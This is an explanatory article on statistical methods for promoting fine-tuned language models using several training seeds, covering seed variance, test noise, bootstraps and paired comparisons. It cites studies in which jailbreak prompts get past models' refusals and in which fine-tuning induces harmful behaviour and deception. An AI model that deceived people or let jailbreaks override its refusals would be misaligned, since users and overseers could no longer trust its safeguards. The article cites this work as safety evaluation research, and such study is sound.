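# Promoting fine-tuned models on results from several training seeds: how many seeds are needed and how to fix the decision rule in advance

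## What is being promoted: a training recipe or one set of weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen body of data, for instance to make a language model follow instructions, reason in Greek or refuse dangerous requests. Developers fine-tune again whenever they have better data or a better method. Each time, they must decide whether to promote the new model (the candidate) to the next stage, which may be further training, internal use or release, in place of the model now in use (the incumbent). They usually decide by comparing test scores, but running the same fine-tuning procedure twice gives two models with different scores.

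Suppose the incumbent model solves 74 percent of a set of maths problems. A team changes the training data, fine-tunes once and gets 76 percent, but a colleague runs the same script with a different random seed and gets 73. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports a larger spread for models that reason in Greek. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent several weeks building new training sets to try to raise a score on a 1,000-question test. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than that 7.7-point range, and they had to withdraw five conclusions they had already written down.

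### Why two runs of one recipe differ

A recipe consists of a fine-tuning procedure's base model, data, method and settings, but not its seed. The seed is the number that initializes the random number generators used in training. A run is one execution of a recipe with one seed, and a checkpoint is one set of model weights saved from a run.

What the seed controls depends on the fine-tuning method. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used LoRA, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. In their runs, the seed set the starting values of some of those matrices and the order of the training examples. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) had already found sizable differences between runs that varied only in the seed, most of all on small datasets.

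The spread between runs seems to depend little on which source of randomness varies. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models from scratch and measured the standard deviation of the final loss (the quantity that training tries to lower). It was 0.0082 when both starting weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the two sources added up as independent errors do, varying both would have given √(0.0076² + 0.0072²) ≈ 0.0105. These estimates are rough, with only five models per condition, but they are consistent with the idea that almost any disturbance produces most of the spread. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) disturbed training directly and found that extremely small changes early on reliably drove otherwise identical runs apart. The effect shrank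 quickly when the changes came later in training.

Training twice with the same seed on a GPU often gives two different models, because computers round, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU sums many partial results in parallel, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that some programs add each one to the total as soon as it is ready, so the order can change from run to run. The resulting error is tiny, but *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which a one-bit change in the starting weights led to a vastly different final model.

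Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how closely repeating a seed reproduces a model. They retrained a published one-billion-parameter model from scratch twice, with its original seed and identical starting weights. They then gave all the models the same safety training and compared which jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) worked on each. The correlation was 0.844 between models from the same seed, 0.814 between models from different seeds, and 0.985 between safety-trained copies of the same pretrained model. Sharing a seed therefore made the models only slightly more alike. Repeats of a short fine-tune may well differ less than repeats of a whole pretraining run, but a team that wants the same model again should keep the weights rather than rely on the seed.

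Engineers can remove this source of variation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives each processor its own buffer, adds the buffers in a fixed order, and reports a minimal loss of speed. This makes a run repeatable, which helps with debugging, but it doesn't reduce the spread between seeds or show the team how other seeds would perform.

### Two questions that need different evidence

Comparing two recipes means comparing their average scores over training runs. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) distinguishes an artifact, meaning one trained model, from the procedure that produced it. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues released 25 models with the paper, alike except for their seeds, so that others could study the procedure. In the paper's notation, L(s) is the expected score of the model from seed s over all the test items one might draw, and the recipe's score, θ, is the average of L(s) over seeds. A candidate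 recipe is better than the incumbent if δ = θ(candidate) − θ(incumbent) is above zero, so the null hypothesis is δ ≤ 0.

Whether a checkpoint is good enough to ship depends on L(s) for the one seed whose weights users will get, not on an average over seeds. A team can test those weights directly, on as many questions as it can run.

Ten thousand test questions put to one checkpoint are therefore ten thousand observations of that checkpoint but only one observation of its recipe. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, similarly warns against treating a million measurements from one simulation as a million independent experiments. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour induced by fine-tuning, covers 104 combinations of model and dataset with one seed each, and acknowledges that its error bars leave out much of the variation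 between runs. Its finding that deception rises consistently across models recurs over many runs, so it is better supported than a comparison of two particular datasets on one model, which rests on a single run for each dataset.

The answers for the recipe and for the weights can also differ. In the invented scores below, run 1 of each recipe is the checkpoint proposed for release or, for the incumbent, the one already in use. The team trained the other four runs only to learn about the recipe. The scores do not include test error.

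| Recipe | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 75 | 74 | 73 | 74 | 74 | 74.0 |
| Candidate A | 72 | 78 | 77 | 79 | 76 | 76.4 |
| Candidate B | 77 | 71 | 70 | 72 | 70 | 72.0 |

Candidate A is the better recipe by 2.4 points, but its proposed checkpoint is three points worse than the one in use. The team should adopt the recipe and ship a checkpoint from a different run. Candidate B is a worse recipe that happened to produce a good checkpoint. The team could justify shipping that checkpoint, but not using the recipe for the next model.

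*ufakzeka-1* (Teke, 2026) describes a case close to candidate A. Teke built a small Turkish chat model and checked it against nine release gates, conditions that a candidate has to pass. One gate tested whether the model kept a correct answer when the user insisted on a wrong number. A later recipe raised the number of successes from 16 of 36 trials to between 21 and 29 across three seeds. Another gate tested whether the model still knew the user's name after a long story. The released checkpoint failed it 38 times in 200, and the three new ones failed 30, 46 and 59 times. The recipe improved the wrong-number result with all three seeds, but whether a checkpoint was fit to replace the released one depended on the seed.

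### What the other runs are good for when only one checkpoint ships

Even if a team can test weights directly, one reason to do other runs is to learn where a gain came from, since the team will use the new data or method in later models. Comparing a single run with the change to a single run without it is a poor way to find out. Chang and colleagues compared 25 pretraining datasets by how often jailbreaks succeeded against the resulting models. In 23.4 percent of comparisons, using one model per dataset ranked a pair of datasets in the opposite order from using the full set of models.

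The scores from the other seeds also matter when the model is retrained. Most recipes are run more than once, because someone corrects the data or a new base model comes out. A team that shipped candidate B at 77 should expect about 72 from its next run. Without the other four scores, it would mistake the five-point drop for a regression and look for a cause that does not exist.

The remaining reason concerns behaviour that nobody tested. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the usual test. They then tested the models on sentences with subject and object swapped, where a model has to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these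 sentences ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in general terms. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the same source as the training set but not used in training. Training picks one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and they may behave very differently in use. The paper distinguishes this from a more familiar failure, in which the training data themselves reward a bad shortcut, so identically trained models should all show the same defect. Under underspecification, the defect appears with some seeds and not others. D'Amour and colleagues found such variation in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records by running stress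 tests, which are evaluations aimed at one particular behaviour.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, found that seeds change individual predictions as well as average scores. A simulation study for medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), added seed variance to the usual comparison of two models and examined how much more evidence is then needed to call one better. Larger models may vary less across seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, observed that larger models trained with different seeds become similar again faster late in training, while smaller ones never do.

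Chang and colleagues found that the best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model stayed the best in 27 percent of pairs after a new pretraining seed, and in 67 percent after a new safety-training seed. Much of the difference between such models is therefore already in the base model, and fine-tuned models that share a base are likely to resemble one another more than models trained separately from scratch. But they are not interchangeable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports different harmfulness scores for models that differ only in the fine-tuning seed, and the 100 models of McCoy and colleagues all shared one base. Results from other runs cannot establish how the shipped checkpoint behaves. If runs with equal scores differ in some behaviour, though, the ordinary test score evidently does not determine that behaviour, and the team has to check it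 on the shipped weights.

### Two errors and their costs

A promotion decision can go wrong by promoting a worse model or by rejecting a better one. A test's power is the probability that it gives a positive result when the effect it looks for is real, so a test with low power rejects more of the better models. Low power also raises the share of promotions that are mistakes. In a hypothetical set of 100 candidates, 20 are better than the incumbent, and the test wrongly passes 5 percent of the other 80, which is four models. With 50 percent power, the team promotes those four and ten better models, so 29 percent of its promotions are mistakes. With 80 percent power, it promotes 16 better models, and the share of mistakes falls to 20 percent.

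Which mistake is worse depends partly on the metric. Capability metrics measure how well a model does its work, such as the share of maths problems it solves, and safety metrics measure how often it does harm or fails to prevent it. Training can improve some metrics while worsening others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that further training could reduce refusals of harmless requests while increasing compliance with harmful ones. A candidate usually has to show that its capability has improved, but only that its safety has not worsened by more than a small margin.

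This changes the effect of a weak test. If a noisy capability comparison finds no significant difference, the team keeps the incumbent and loses little. But if the team treats finding no significant increase in harmful answers as a pass, a noisy safety comparison lets the candidate through because the test was poor. The burden of proof has to be on the candidate in both cases.

For ordinary errors, a team can calculate whether switching models is worthwhile. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), which studies systems that detect network intrusions, assigns a cost λₑ to each error and a cost λᵤ to deploying an update. Let e and e′ be the error rates of the incumbent and the candidate over the next N cases. Switching is worthwhile when N · λₑ · (e − e′) > λᵤ. The formula excludes the cost of training because the team has already spent that money. With invented figures of a million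 cases, one cent per error and $200 to switch, the candidate's error rate must be more than 200 / 10,000 = 2 percentage points lower, so the two-point gain from the opening example would only break even.

Serious safety failures fit this formula badly. One of them may do more harm than thousands of wrong sums, and withdrawing the model afterwards does not undo it. Wrongly rejecting a candidate mostly causes delay, since the team can propose it again with more evidence. The incumbent also has a record in use that no candidate has yet. For these reasons, the usual default is to keep the incumbent, and written rules often say so. *ECG-RSI* (2026), which covers models that read electrocardiograms, promotes only an eligible candidate and otherwise retains the parent model. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) counts a check that nobody carried out as failed. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*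 (2026) describes stages between approval and full use, with a small share of traffic going to the candidate first. Such stages reduce the harm from a wrong promotion but do not eliminate it.

The default of keeping the current model is only as good as that model, though. If it has a known flaw, such as answering a class of dangerous requests, every week of delay is also a safety risk, and requiring near-certainty before any change will leave the flaw in place.

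## Telling seed variance apart from test noise

A checkpoint's score on a finite set of test items is only an estimate of its true score. When a team trains several runs of one recipe, the observed scores differ both because the runs produce different models and because the test measures each model with some error. Adding test items reduces only the measurement error. A team that overlooks this will tend to add more items, because they cost little, and then trust its average far too much.

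In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) broke down the variance of benchmark results by source and studied how it makes improvements harder to detect. Citing that work, Knopov and Shvai (2026) write in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that this variance is often as large as the improvements researchers report. They also note that radiology has long had the same problem when several doctors read the same scans. The doctors correspond to training runs and the scans to test items.

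### One score, two sources of error

The simplest model of the problem has two levels:

observed score = recipe mean + seed effect + test noise

The recipe mean, θ, is the average true score over all seeds. A run's seed effect is the difference between its true score and θ, and the variance of this effect over seeds, σ², is the seed variance. Test noise is the difference between a run's score on the sampled test items and its true score. The variance of test noise, averaged over runs, is v.

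Proposition 1 of Knopov and Shvai covers the case where each run gets its own fresh draw of items. Test noise then has mean zero for every run, whatever its seed effect, so the variance of one observed score is the seed variance σ² plus the test-noise variance v. The mean of n runs has variance (σ² + v)/n. If p is the share of answers of some kind, such as harmful ones, and a run answers m prompts, then v is about p(1 − p)/m. Using ten times as many prompts divides v by ten but leaves σ² unchanged, because testing each model on more prompts doesn't reduce the differences between models trained with different seeds.

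In an invented example, a team trains five runs and tests each on 1,000 fresh prompts. The mean rate of harmful answers is 2 percent, and the seed standard deviation is 1 percentage point. In squared points, the seed variance is 1 and the test-noise variance is 0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000 × 10,000 = 0.196. The standard error of the mean is √((1 + 0.196)/5) = 0.49 points.

Pooling the 5,000 answers as if one model had given them all produces a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 5,000), or 0.20 points, and a 95 percent interval from 1.6 to 2.4 percent. The correct interval is much wider, from about 0.6 to 3.4 percent, partly because five runs give only a rough estimate of their own spread, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.78 (from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom). If the limit for release were 3 percent, the recipe would pass under the pooled calculation but fail under the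 correct one.

The same formula shows what other budgets would buy:

| Runs | Prompts per run | Total answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.45 |
| 5 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.45 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 250 | 5,000 | 0.30 |

A team can compute the standard error without knowing the seed variance σ² and the test-noise variance v separately. Suppose the five observed rates were 0.8, 1.4, 2.1, 2.4 and 3.3 percent. Their sample variance is 0.915 squared points, which estimates σ² + v because each rate already contains its own test noise. The standard error is √(0.915/5) = 0.43 points. To estimate the seed variance alone, the team subtracts the test noise, which gives 0.915 − 0.195 = 0.72, or a standard deviation of 0.85 points. The team can use this estimate to judge whether adding more prompts is worthwhile.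 Here it hardly is, because most of the variance comes from the seeds.

### When all runs share one test set

In practice, teams score every run on the same benchmark. An unusually hard set of questions lowers all the scores together, so teams can't detect this effect from the spread between runs.

Proposition 2 of Knopov and Shvai deals with this by taking the test set T as given. Each run of a recipe is then an independent repetition of the same procedure, training a model and scoring it on T. The sample variance of the scores still estimates the variance from everything that changes between runs, and dividing it by n still estimates the variance of the mean. But the result now describes Δ(T), the difference between the recipes on this test set, rather than Δ, the difference over all the items the team might have drawn.

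How far apart those two are depends on which effects of T cancel when one recipe's mean is subtracted from the other's. Suppose T contains unusually tricky prompts that add half a point to the harmful-answer rate of every run of both recipes. The subtraction removes that half point. But suppose T also contains many medical questions, and the candidate's new training data happen to be strong on medicine. Only the candidate gets that advantage, so it stays in the difference. All the candidate's runs share it, so training more of them doesn't shrink it and the spread between them doesn't reveal it.

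If the items in T are a random sample from a larger pool, resampling them shows how much the choice of items could affect the results. No calculation on a single benchmark can show whether the pool resembles what users will ask, so the team needs other benchmarks to check that.

Sharing a test set also makes an opposite mistake possible. Knopov and Shvai examined 25 BERT models with an average accuracy of 92 percent on a sentiment test of 872 sentences. The binomial formula gives test noise of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 872), or 0.92 points, but the standard deviation between runs was only 0.49 points. The spread was smaller because all 25 models got the same 82 percent of the sentences right. The formula applies when each run is tested on newly drawn sentences, and these runs shared one test set. Adding the 0.92 points to the observed spread would have quadrupled the estimated number of runs needed.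 Subtracting it, as in the five-run example with fresh prompts, would have given a negative seed variance.

### Four sources instead of two

To see which part of the test noise cancels, one has to split it further. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, did this for small game-playing agents that learn to pick up a red ball in a grid world. He trained 30 seeds of each of two designs, one with memory and one without, tested every agent on the same 64 maps, and then replayed each finished agent three more times with new random draws for its actions. His model is

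result = overall mean + seed + map + seed × map + repeat noise

The map term covers maps that are hard for every agent. The seed × map term, an interaction, covers maps that are easier for one seed than for others. Repeat noise makes the same weights succeed on a map once and fail the next time. For a language model, prompts replace the maps, and the repeats are answers sampled again from the same model.

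An analysis of variance estimates the four parts in turn, starting with repeat noise. Answers from the same run to the same prompt can differ only through repeat noise, so their spread estimates it directly. Next, one averages the repeats into a table with a row for each run and a column for each prompt, and subtracts from each cell the value its row and column averages predict. The spread of what remains reflects the interaction plus some repeat noise, which one can subtract because it has already been estimated. The spread of the row averages then gives the seed variance, and the spread of the column averages gives the prompt variance, once the contributions of the interaction and repeat noise are subtracted from each.

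The calculation uses mean squares, which are sums of squared deviations divided by their degrees of freedom. In another invented example, each of five runs answers each of 200 prompts four times, with a harmful answer scored 1 and any other scored 0. The mean squares are 0.1055 for runs, 0.1455 for prompts, 0.0255 for the interaction between runs and prompts, and 0.0095 for repeats.

| Part | How to get it | Variance | Divide by | Adds to the variance of the mean |
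|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat noise | 0.0095 | 0.0095 | 5 × 200 × 4 | 0.0000024 |
| Seed × prompt | (0.0255 − 0.0095) / 4 | 0.0040 | 5 × 200 | 0.0000040 |
| Seed | (0.1055 − 0.0255) / (200 × 4) | 0.0001 | 5 | 0.0000200 |
| Prompt | (0.1455 − 0.0255) / (5 × 4) | 0.0060 | 200 | 0.0000300 |

For a claim about only these 200 prompts, the prompt row is left out. The other three rows add up to 0.0000264, which gives a standard error of 0.51 points. For a claim about prompts in general, the prompt row is included, and the standard error rises to 0.75 points. Sampling a hundred answers to each prompt instead of four would lower the first standard error from 0.51 to 0.49 points at best. The seed variance in the table is a rough estimate because it comes from only five runs. The estimate can even be negative, in which case it is reported as zero by convention.

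In Reveron-Fonseca's agents without memory, the variances were 0.0032 for seeds, 0.0911 for maps, 0.0184 for the interaction and 0.1313 for repeats. One agent's score on the fixed 64 maps therefore had a variance of 0.0032 + (0.0184 + 0.1313)/64 = 0.0055. Repeat noise made up 37 percent of this, compared with 16 percent for the agents with memory. Claims about new maps are harder to support, because the map variance alone, 0.0911/64, makes the average uncertain by about ±7.4 percentage points, and adding seeds cannot reduce that.

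He also recorded whether each run's success rate had passed a threshold at two tests in a row. Repeat noise accounted for 76 percent of the variation in that yes-or-no verdict, and replaying the same saved weights changed it for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. These are tiny networks on one task, so the numbers won't carry over to language models. But many promotion gates also reduce a run to pass or fail, so their verdicts are probably vulnerable to test noise too.

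Some evidence links the seed × prompt interaction in language models to how narrowly the model prefers the right answer. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) used eight versions of a 410-million-parameter model that differ in their seeds. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the questions whose answers changed most between seeds tended to be those where the model only narrowly preferred the right answer (a correlation of −0.57). On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning whose makers filtered out the easy items, the correlation was close to zero (−0.08), perhaps because nearly every item there is a close call.

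*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds prompt wording to the sources of random variation. It separates such random factors, whose effects average out over many wordings, from fixed choices such as the sampling temperature or the scoring method. More repeats at one temperature don't average out the effect of that choice, so a team should report how its result changes under other settings.

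### Intervals that resample the wrong thing

Many teams get their error bars from a bootstrap instead of a formula. They draw a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recompute the score. They do this several hundred times and report the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results. This range shows how much the score depends on which items are in the test set, but not how much it depends on the training seed, because the models stay the same in every resample.

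Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, measured the spread from resampling test items and the spread from changing the training seed on the same tasks. For BERT on a sentiment task, resampling the test items gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.006. Training BERT with 100 different seeds gave an average of 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.111, so the average across seeds was far outside the range that resampling implied. Yuan and Zobel didn't tune the training settings for each model, which may have caused some runs to fail and widened the spread across seeds. For T5, another language model, the standard deviations on a question-answering task were much closer, at 0.012 from resampling and 0.020 across seeds.

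Knopov and Shvai used a simulation to measure how often such intervals miss the true difference. They compared two recipes with no true difference on a shared test set of 4,000 items. The metric was AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. They tried seed standard deviations of 0.002, 0.005 and 0.01 and between two and twelve runs per recipe, repeating each setting 1,000 times. At the largest seed standard deviation, 95 percent intervals built by resampling only test items contained the true difference about 53 percent of the time. Averaging more runs did not help, because it narrowed the interval in the same proportion as it brought the estimate closer to the true difference.

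The obvious fix is to resample the runs as well. Sellam and colleagues introduced a method for this, the Multi-Bootstrap, with their 25 BERT models. Each round draws seeds and test items, both with replacement, and averages the drawn seeds' scores on the drawn items. The spread of these averages over many rounds estimates the error from both sources together. If each pretrained model has several fine-tuning runs, the method averages those first, so that ten fine-tunes of one base don't count as ten independent models.

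They applied it to two ways of reducing gender bias, measured by how closely a model's guesses about pronouns followed the actual share of men and women in 60 occupations. One continued training existing models on text with swapped pronouns, and the other trained new models on such text from scratch. Training from scratch gave lower bias, 0.192 against 0.256. Resampling only seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, resampling only occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132. The seeds-only result looked strong because it treated the 60 occupations as if they were all the occupations there are.

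The Multi-Bootstrap used 25 seeds, and this kind of method becomes unreliable with only two or three. In the simulation, a similar two-level bootstrap covered the truth only 83.5 percent of the time with two runs per recipe and the largest seed spread, and 72.5 percent when the runs' scores on individual items were more strongly correlated. On average, a bootstrap of n values estimates the variance of their mean at (n − 1)/n of its true size, which is half with two runs and two thirds with three. With two runs per recipe and negligible test noise, the interval contains zero only if the two recipes' ranges overlap. If the recipes are equally good, their four runs can rank in six equally likely orders, and the ranges don't overlap in two of them (AABB and BBAA), so a "95 percent" interval covers the truth at most two times in three.

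Coverage recovered to 94 or 95 percent with five to eight runs in the main setting, but with the stronger correlation it was still 90 percent at five runs. Where seed variance was very small, the method's intervals were too wide instead.

For two or three runs, Knopov and Shvai recommend Welch's t interval, which treats each run's score as one observation and lets the recipes have different spreads. On real data with two runs per method, their 95 percent bootstrap interval ran from −0.005 to 0.016, while the Welch interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043 even though its level was only 90 percent. The Welch interval is the more believable of the two, and they also use it to test whether two recipes are practically equivalent.

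### Pairing runs by seed

A team can also reduce the noise in a comparison by pairing the runs, training both recipes with the same seeds and analysing the difference within each pair. If a seed that raises the incumbent's score also raises the candidate's, the shared effect cancels in the difference, just as the difficulty of shared test items does.

If both recipes have a seed standard deviation of 1 point and the two runs in each pair have correlation r, the standard error of the difference over five pairs is √(2(1 − r)/5), ignoring test noise. It is 0.28 points at r = 0.8 and 0.63 at r = 0, which is the same as without pairing. But five paired differences leave four degrees of freedom, while ten separate runs leave eight, so pairing raises the multiplier for a 95 percent interval from 2.31 to 2.78. With five pairs, pairing therefore narrows the interval only if the correlation is above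 roughly 0.3.

Pairing works best when the two runs share much more than a seed number. In the study by Sellam and colleagues, the bias scores of the 25 original models ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, and after extra training on swapped pronouns they ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. The ranges overlap, but each new model was trained further from one of the originals, and the score fell for most of them. In the paired analysis, the average reduction was 0.162 (p = 0.001).

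Training two different recipes with the same seed may not make their comparison any less noisy. If the candidate has different training data, the seed shuffles a different list, and if its code draws one extra random number early on, every later random choice differs too. Reveron-Fonseca paired his two designs by seed. Their scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, so the gap between unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of √(8.7² + 8.2²) = 12.0 points. His interval for the average gap implies a standard deviation of about 12.2, so pairing by seed seems to have removed none of the noise.

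Knopov and Shvai found similar results for small image classifiers. The correlations between same-seed runs were −0.23 and −0.44 in two comparisons of ten pairs, and neither was distinguishable from zero. For BERT models that shared a pretrained base and differed in learning rate, the correlation on the sentiment test was 0.48, which is high enough for pairing to help. A team can compute r from its pilot runs before relying on it. The team has to choose between a paired and an unpaired analysis before the comparison, because otherwise it could pick whichever one gives the result it prefers.

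In fine-tuning, both recipes usually start from the same base model, so every run shares its influence. The conclusion then holds for that base model, much as it holds for a shared test set, and a new base model may require new runs.

### Standard deviations that are not seed variance

Papers and dashboards report many "±" figures, but few describe the spread between training runs. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about fine-tuning on small budgets, warns that the standard deviation used to calculate how many seeds are needed should only be one between independently trained runs. Several other standard deviations are easy to use by mistake.

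The spread between checkpoints of one run measures how much a score varies as training goes on. These checkpoints share a starting point and most of their training history, so they can have similar scores even when the whole run is an outlier. In the Greek experiment of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the last few checkpoints of the first run could not have shown that the second run would score so much lower.

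The spread between prompts measures how much one model's results vary from item to item. For a harmful-answer rate of 2 percent, it is √(0.02 × 0.98), or 14 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts, dividing by √1,000 gives a standard error of 0.44 points for that one checkpoint. Most benchmarks report this standard error as their error bar. For their 1,000-question test, Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated the error from sampling questions at ±3.4 points and found that the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

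The spread between repeated samplings is the most confusing, because papers often call it seed variance. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images and video, has a section under that name. It reports standard deviations below 0.5 points on every task measured when one finished model was run three times with different seeds. The model was not retrained and always chose its most likely next word, so changing the seed could have little effect. The paper warns against using these figures to judge whether two models differ. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) likewise attributes only about 1 percent of the variance in reasoning scores to repeating a whole evaluation. A low figure of this kind means a team can measure a checkpoint again and get nearly the same score, but the next training run may still score several points higher or lower.

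## How much capability and safety scores differ between seeds

Measured standard deviations between seeds range from 0.06 percentage points to almost 17. Both extremes come from capability tests, and the few safety measurements fall between them, at roughly 2 to 4 points. Because the range is so wide, a team has to measure the spread of its own recipe rather than take a typical value from the literature. In most of these measurements the seed changed training, but in some it changed only the sampling of answers from a finished model.

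### Capability scores

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* documented in 2020 that scores vary between seeds. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) measured this variation again in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, using ten training seeds per task. They fine-tuned all 350 million parameters of RoBERTa-large and used LoRA on Llama-3.2-3B, with tasks from the language-understanding benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE. They call their measure of spread a variance, but its formula takes a square root, so the figures are standard deviations.

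RoBERTa's accuracy varied little between seeds on four GLUE tasks, with standard deviations of 0.06 points on QQP (judging whether two questions mean the same thing), 0.38 on QNLI, 0.55 on SST-2 (sentiment) and 0.89 on MRPC. On SuperGLUE, the standard deviation reached 13.30 points on MultiRC (reading comprehension) and 16.83 on COPA (choosing the more plausible cause or effect).

The largest standard deviations probably come from runs that failed to learn. RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, is part of both GLUE and SuperGLUE. RoBERTa averaged 85.0 percent on it in the GLUE experiments, with a standard deviation of 1.48 points, and 72.9 percent in the SuperGLUE experiments, with a standard deviation of 16.67. The SuperGLUE result could be explained if four of the ten runs gave the same answer to every question and scored 52.5 percent, while the other six scored 86.5.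 The average would then be 72.9 and the standard deviation 16.7, and two runs would agree on about 70 percent of the questions, all of which match the published figures. This is only a reconstruction from averages, but if it is right, no run scored anywhere near 73 percent, and a standard deviation describes the recipe badly because each run produces either a good model or a useless one.

Llama's scores varied less between seeds than RoBERTa's on most tasks. Llama's variation ranged from 0.09 points on QQP to 5.17 on COPA. Bui and colleagues suggest that LoRA limits the spread because it trains few parameters, about 2.3 million here. But their comparison can't isolate that effect, since the two models also differ in size and architecture, and Llama varied more than RoBERTa on GLUE's RTE (3.34 points against 1.48). Kirouane and Petrocheilos also used LoRA for their Greek reasoning models,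 and those models' scores ranged over 7.7 points.

The evidence that larger training sets reduce the spread is also weak. For RoBERTa, the correlation between the size of a task's training set and the standard deviation of its scores across seeds was −0.39. With only eleven tasks, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 23 percent of the time. Training-set size also can't explain why RTE had a small spread in one set of experiments and a very large one in the other.

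For reinforcement learning, where a model tries answers and training reinforces the ones that score well, Verma plans for a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. He found that the standard deviation was about a third as large when his model's weights were stored in 4 bits instead of 16. He had earlier claimed, based on one seed, that the two versions were equally good, but he withdrew the claim after checking it against the spread between seeds.

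### Equal accuracy with different answers

Two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many individual questions. Bui and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two models that are each right 60 percent of the time but give the same answer to only 20 percent of the questions. They measure consistency as the share of test items on which two runs give the same answer, averaged over all 45 pairs of their ten seeds.

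RoBERTa's accuracy on QQP had a standard deviation of only 0.06 points, but two runs still disagreed on 4.4 percent of items. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the standard deviation was 2.77 points and two runs disagreed on 19.6 percent of items. Llama varied less on WiC, with a standard deviation of 1.58 points and 14.1 percent disagreement. Although Llama had higher average scores, it was not more consistent in general.

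These changes mostly cancel out, so overall accuracy differs little between runs. If two runs disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The share of questions that both get right is therefore their average accuracy minus half their disagreement. For RoBERTa on MRPC, the average accuracy was 90.34 percent and the disagreement 7.11 percent, which gives 90.34 − 7.11/2 = 86.79, the published value. A team comparing two such runs by accuracy would see a difference of about a point, even though one answer in 14 had changed. On medical or safety questions, which answers changed may matter a great deal.

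Chang and colleagues compared how often models failed to refuse individual prompts in a safety test. They took base models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset, and gave each the same safety training with two further seeds, making 150 models of one billion parameters. The safety-training seed changed only the order of the training examples. Each model answered each of 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times. The researchers then correlated these per-prompt failure rates between models, correcting for the noise from sampling only 20 answers.

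The contrast they found when retraining one model held across all 25 datasets. The average correlation was 0.984 between models that differed only in the safety-training seed, 0.811 with a different pretraining seed, and 0.779 with different pretraining data as well. Models of 150 and 300 million parameters showed the same pattern. Repeating the pretraining with a new seed therefore changed which prompts got past the refusals almost as much as changing both the seed and the data. For a team that keeps its base model, the 0.984 correlation is one of the clearest findings that results vary little between safety-training seeds.

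However, two models' results can be highly correlated even if one model is less safe. If one model failed to refuse 5 percentage points more often than the other on every prompt, the correlation would still be 1, so their overall failure rates have to be compared separately.

### Safety scores after repeated training

Chang and colleagues attributed 49 percent of the variance in the overall non-refusal rate to the pretraining data, 32 percent to the pretraining run, and 19 percent (95 percent interval 11 to 37) to the safety-training seed. One model's rate typically lay 3.44 points from the average for its dataset. The averages for the 25 datasets had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so chance variation between models trained on the same dataset was about as large as the differences between datasets.

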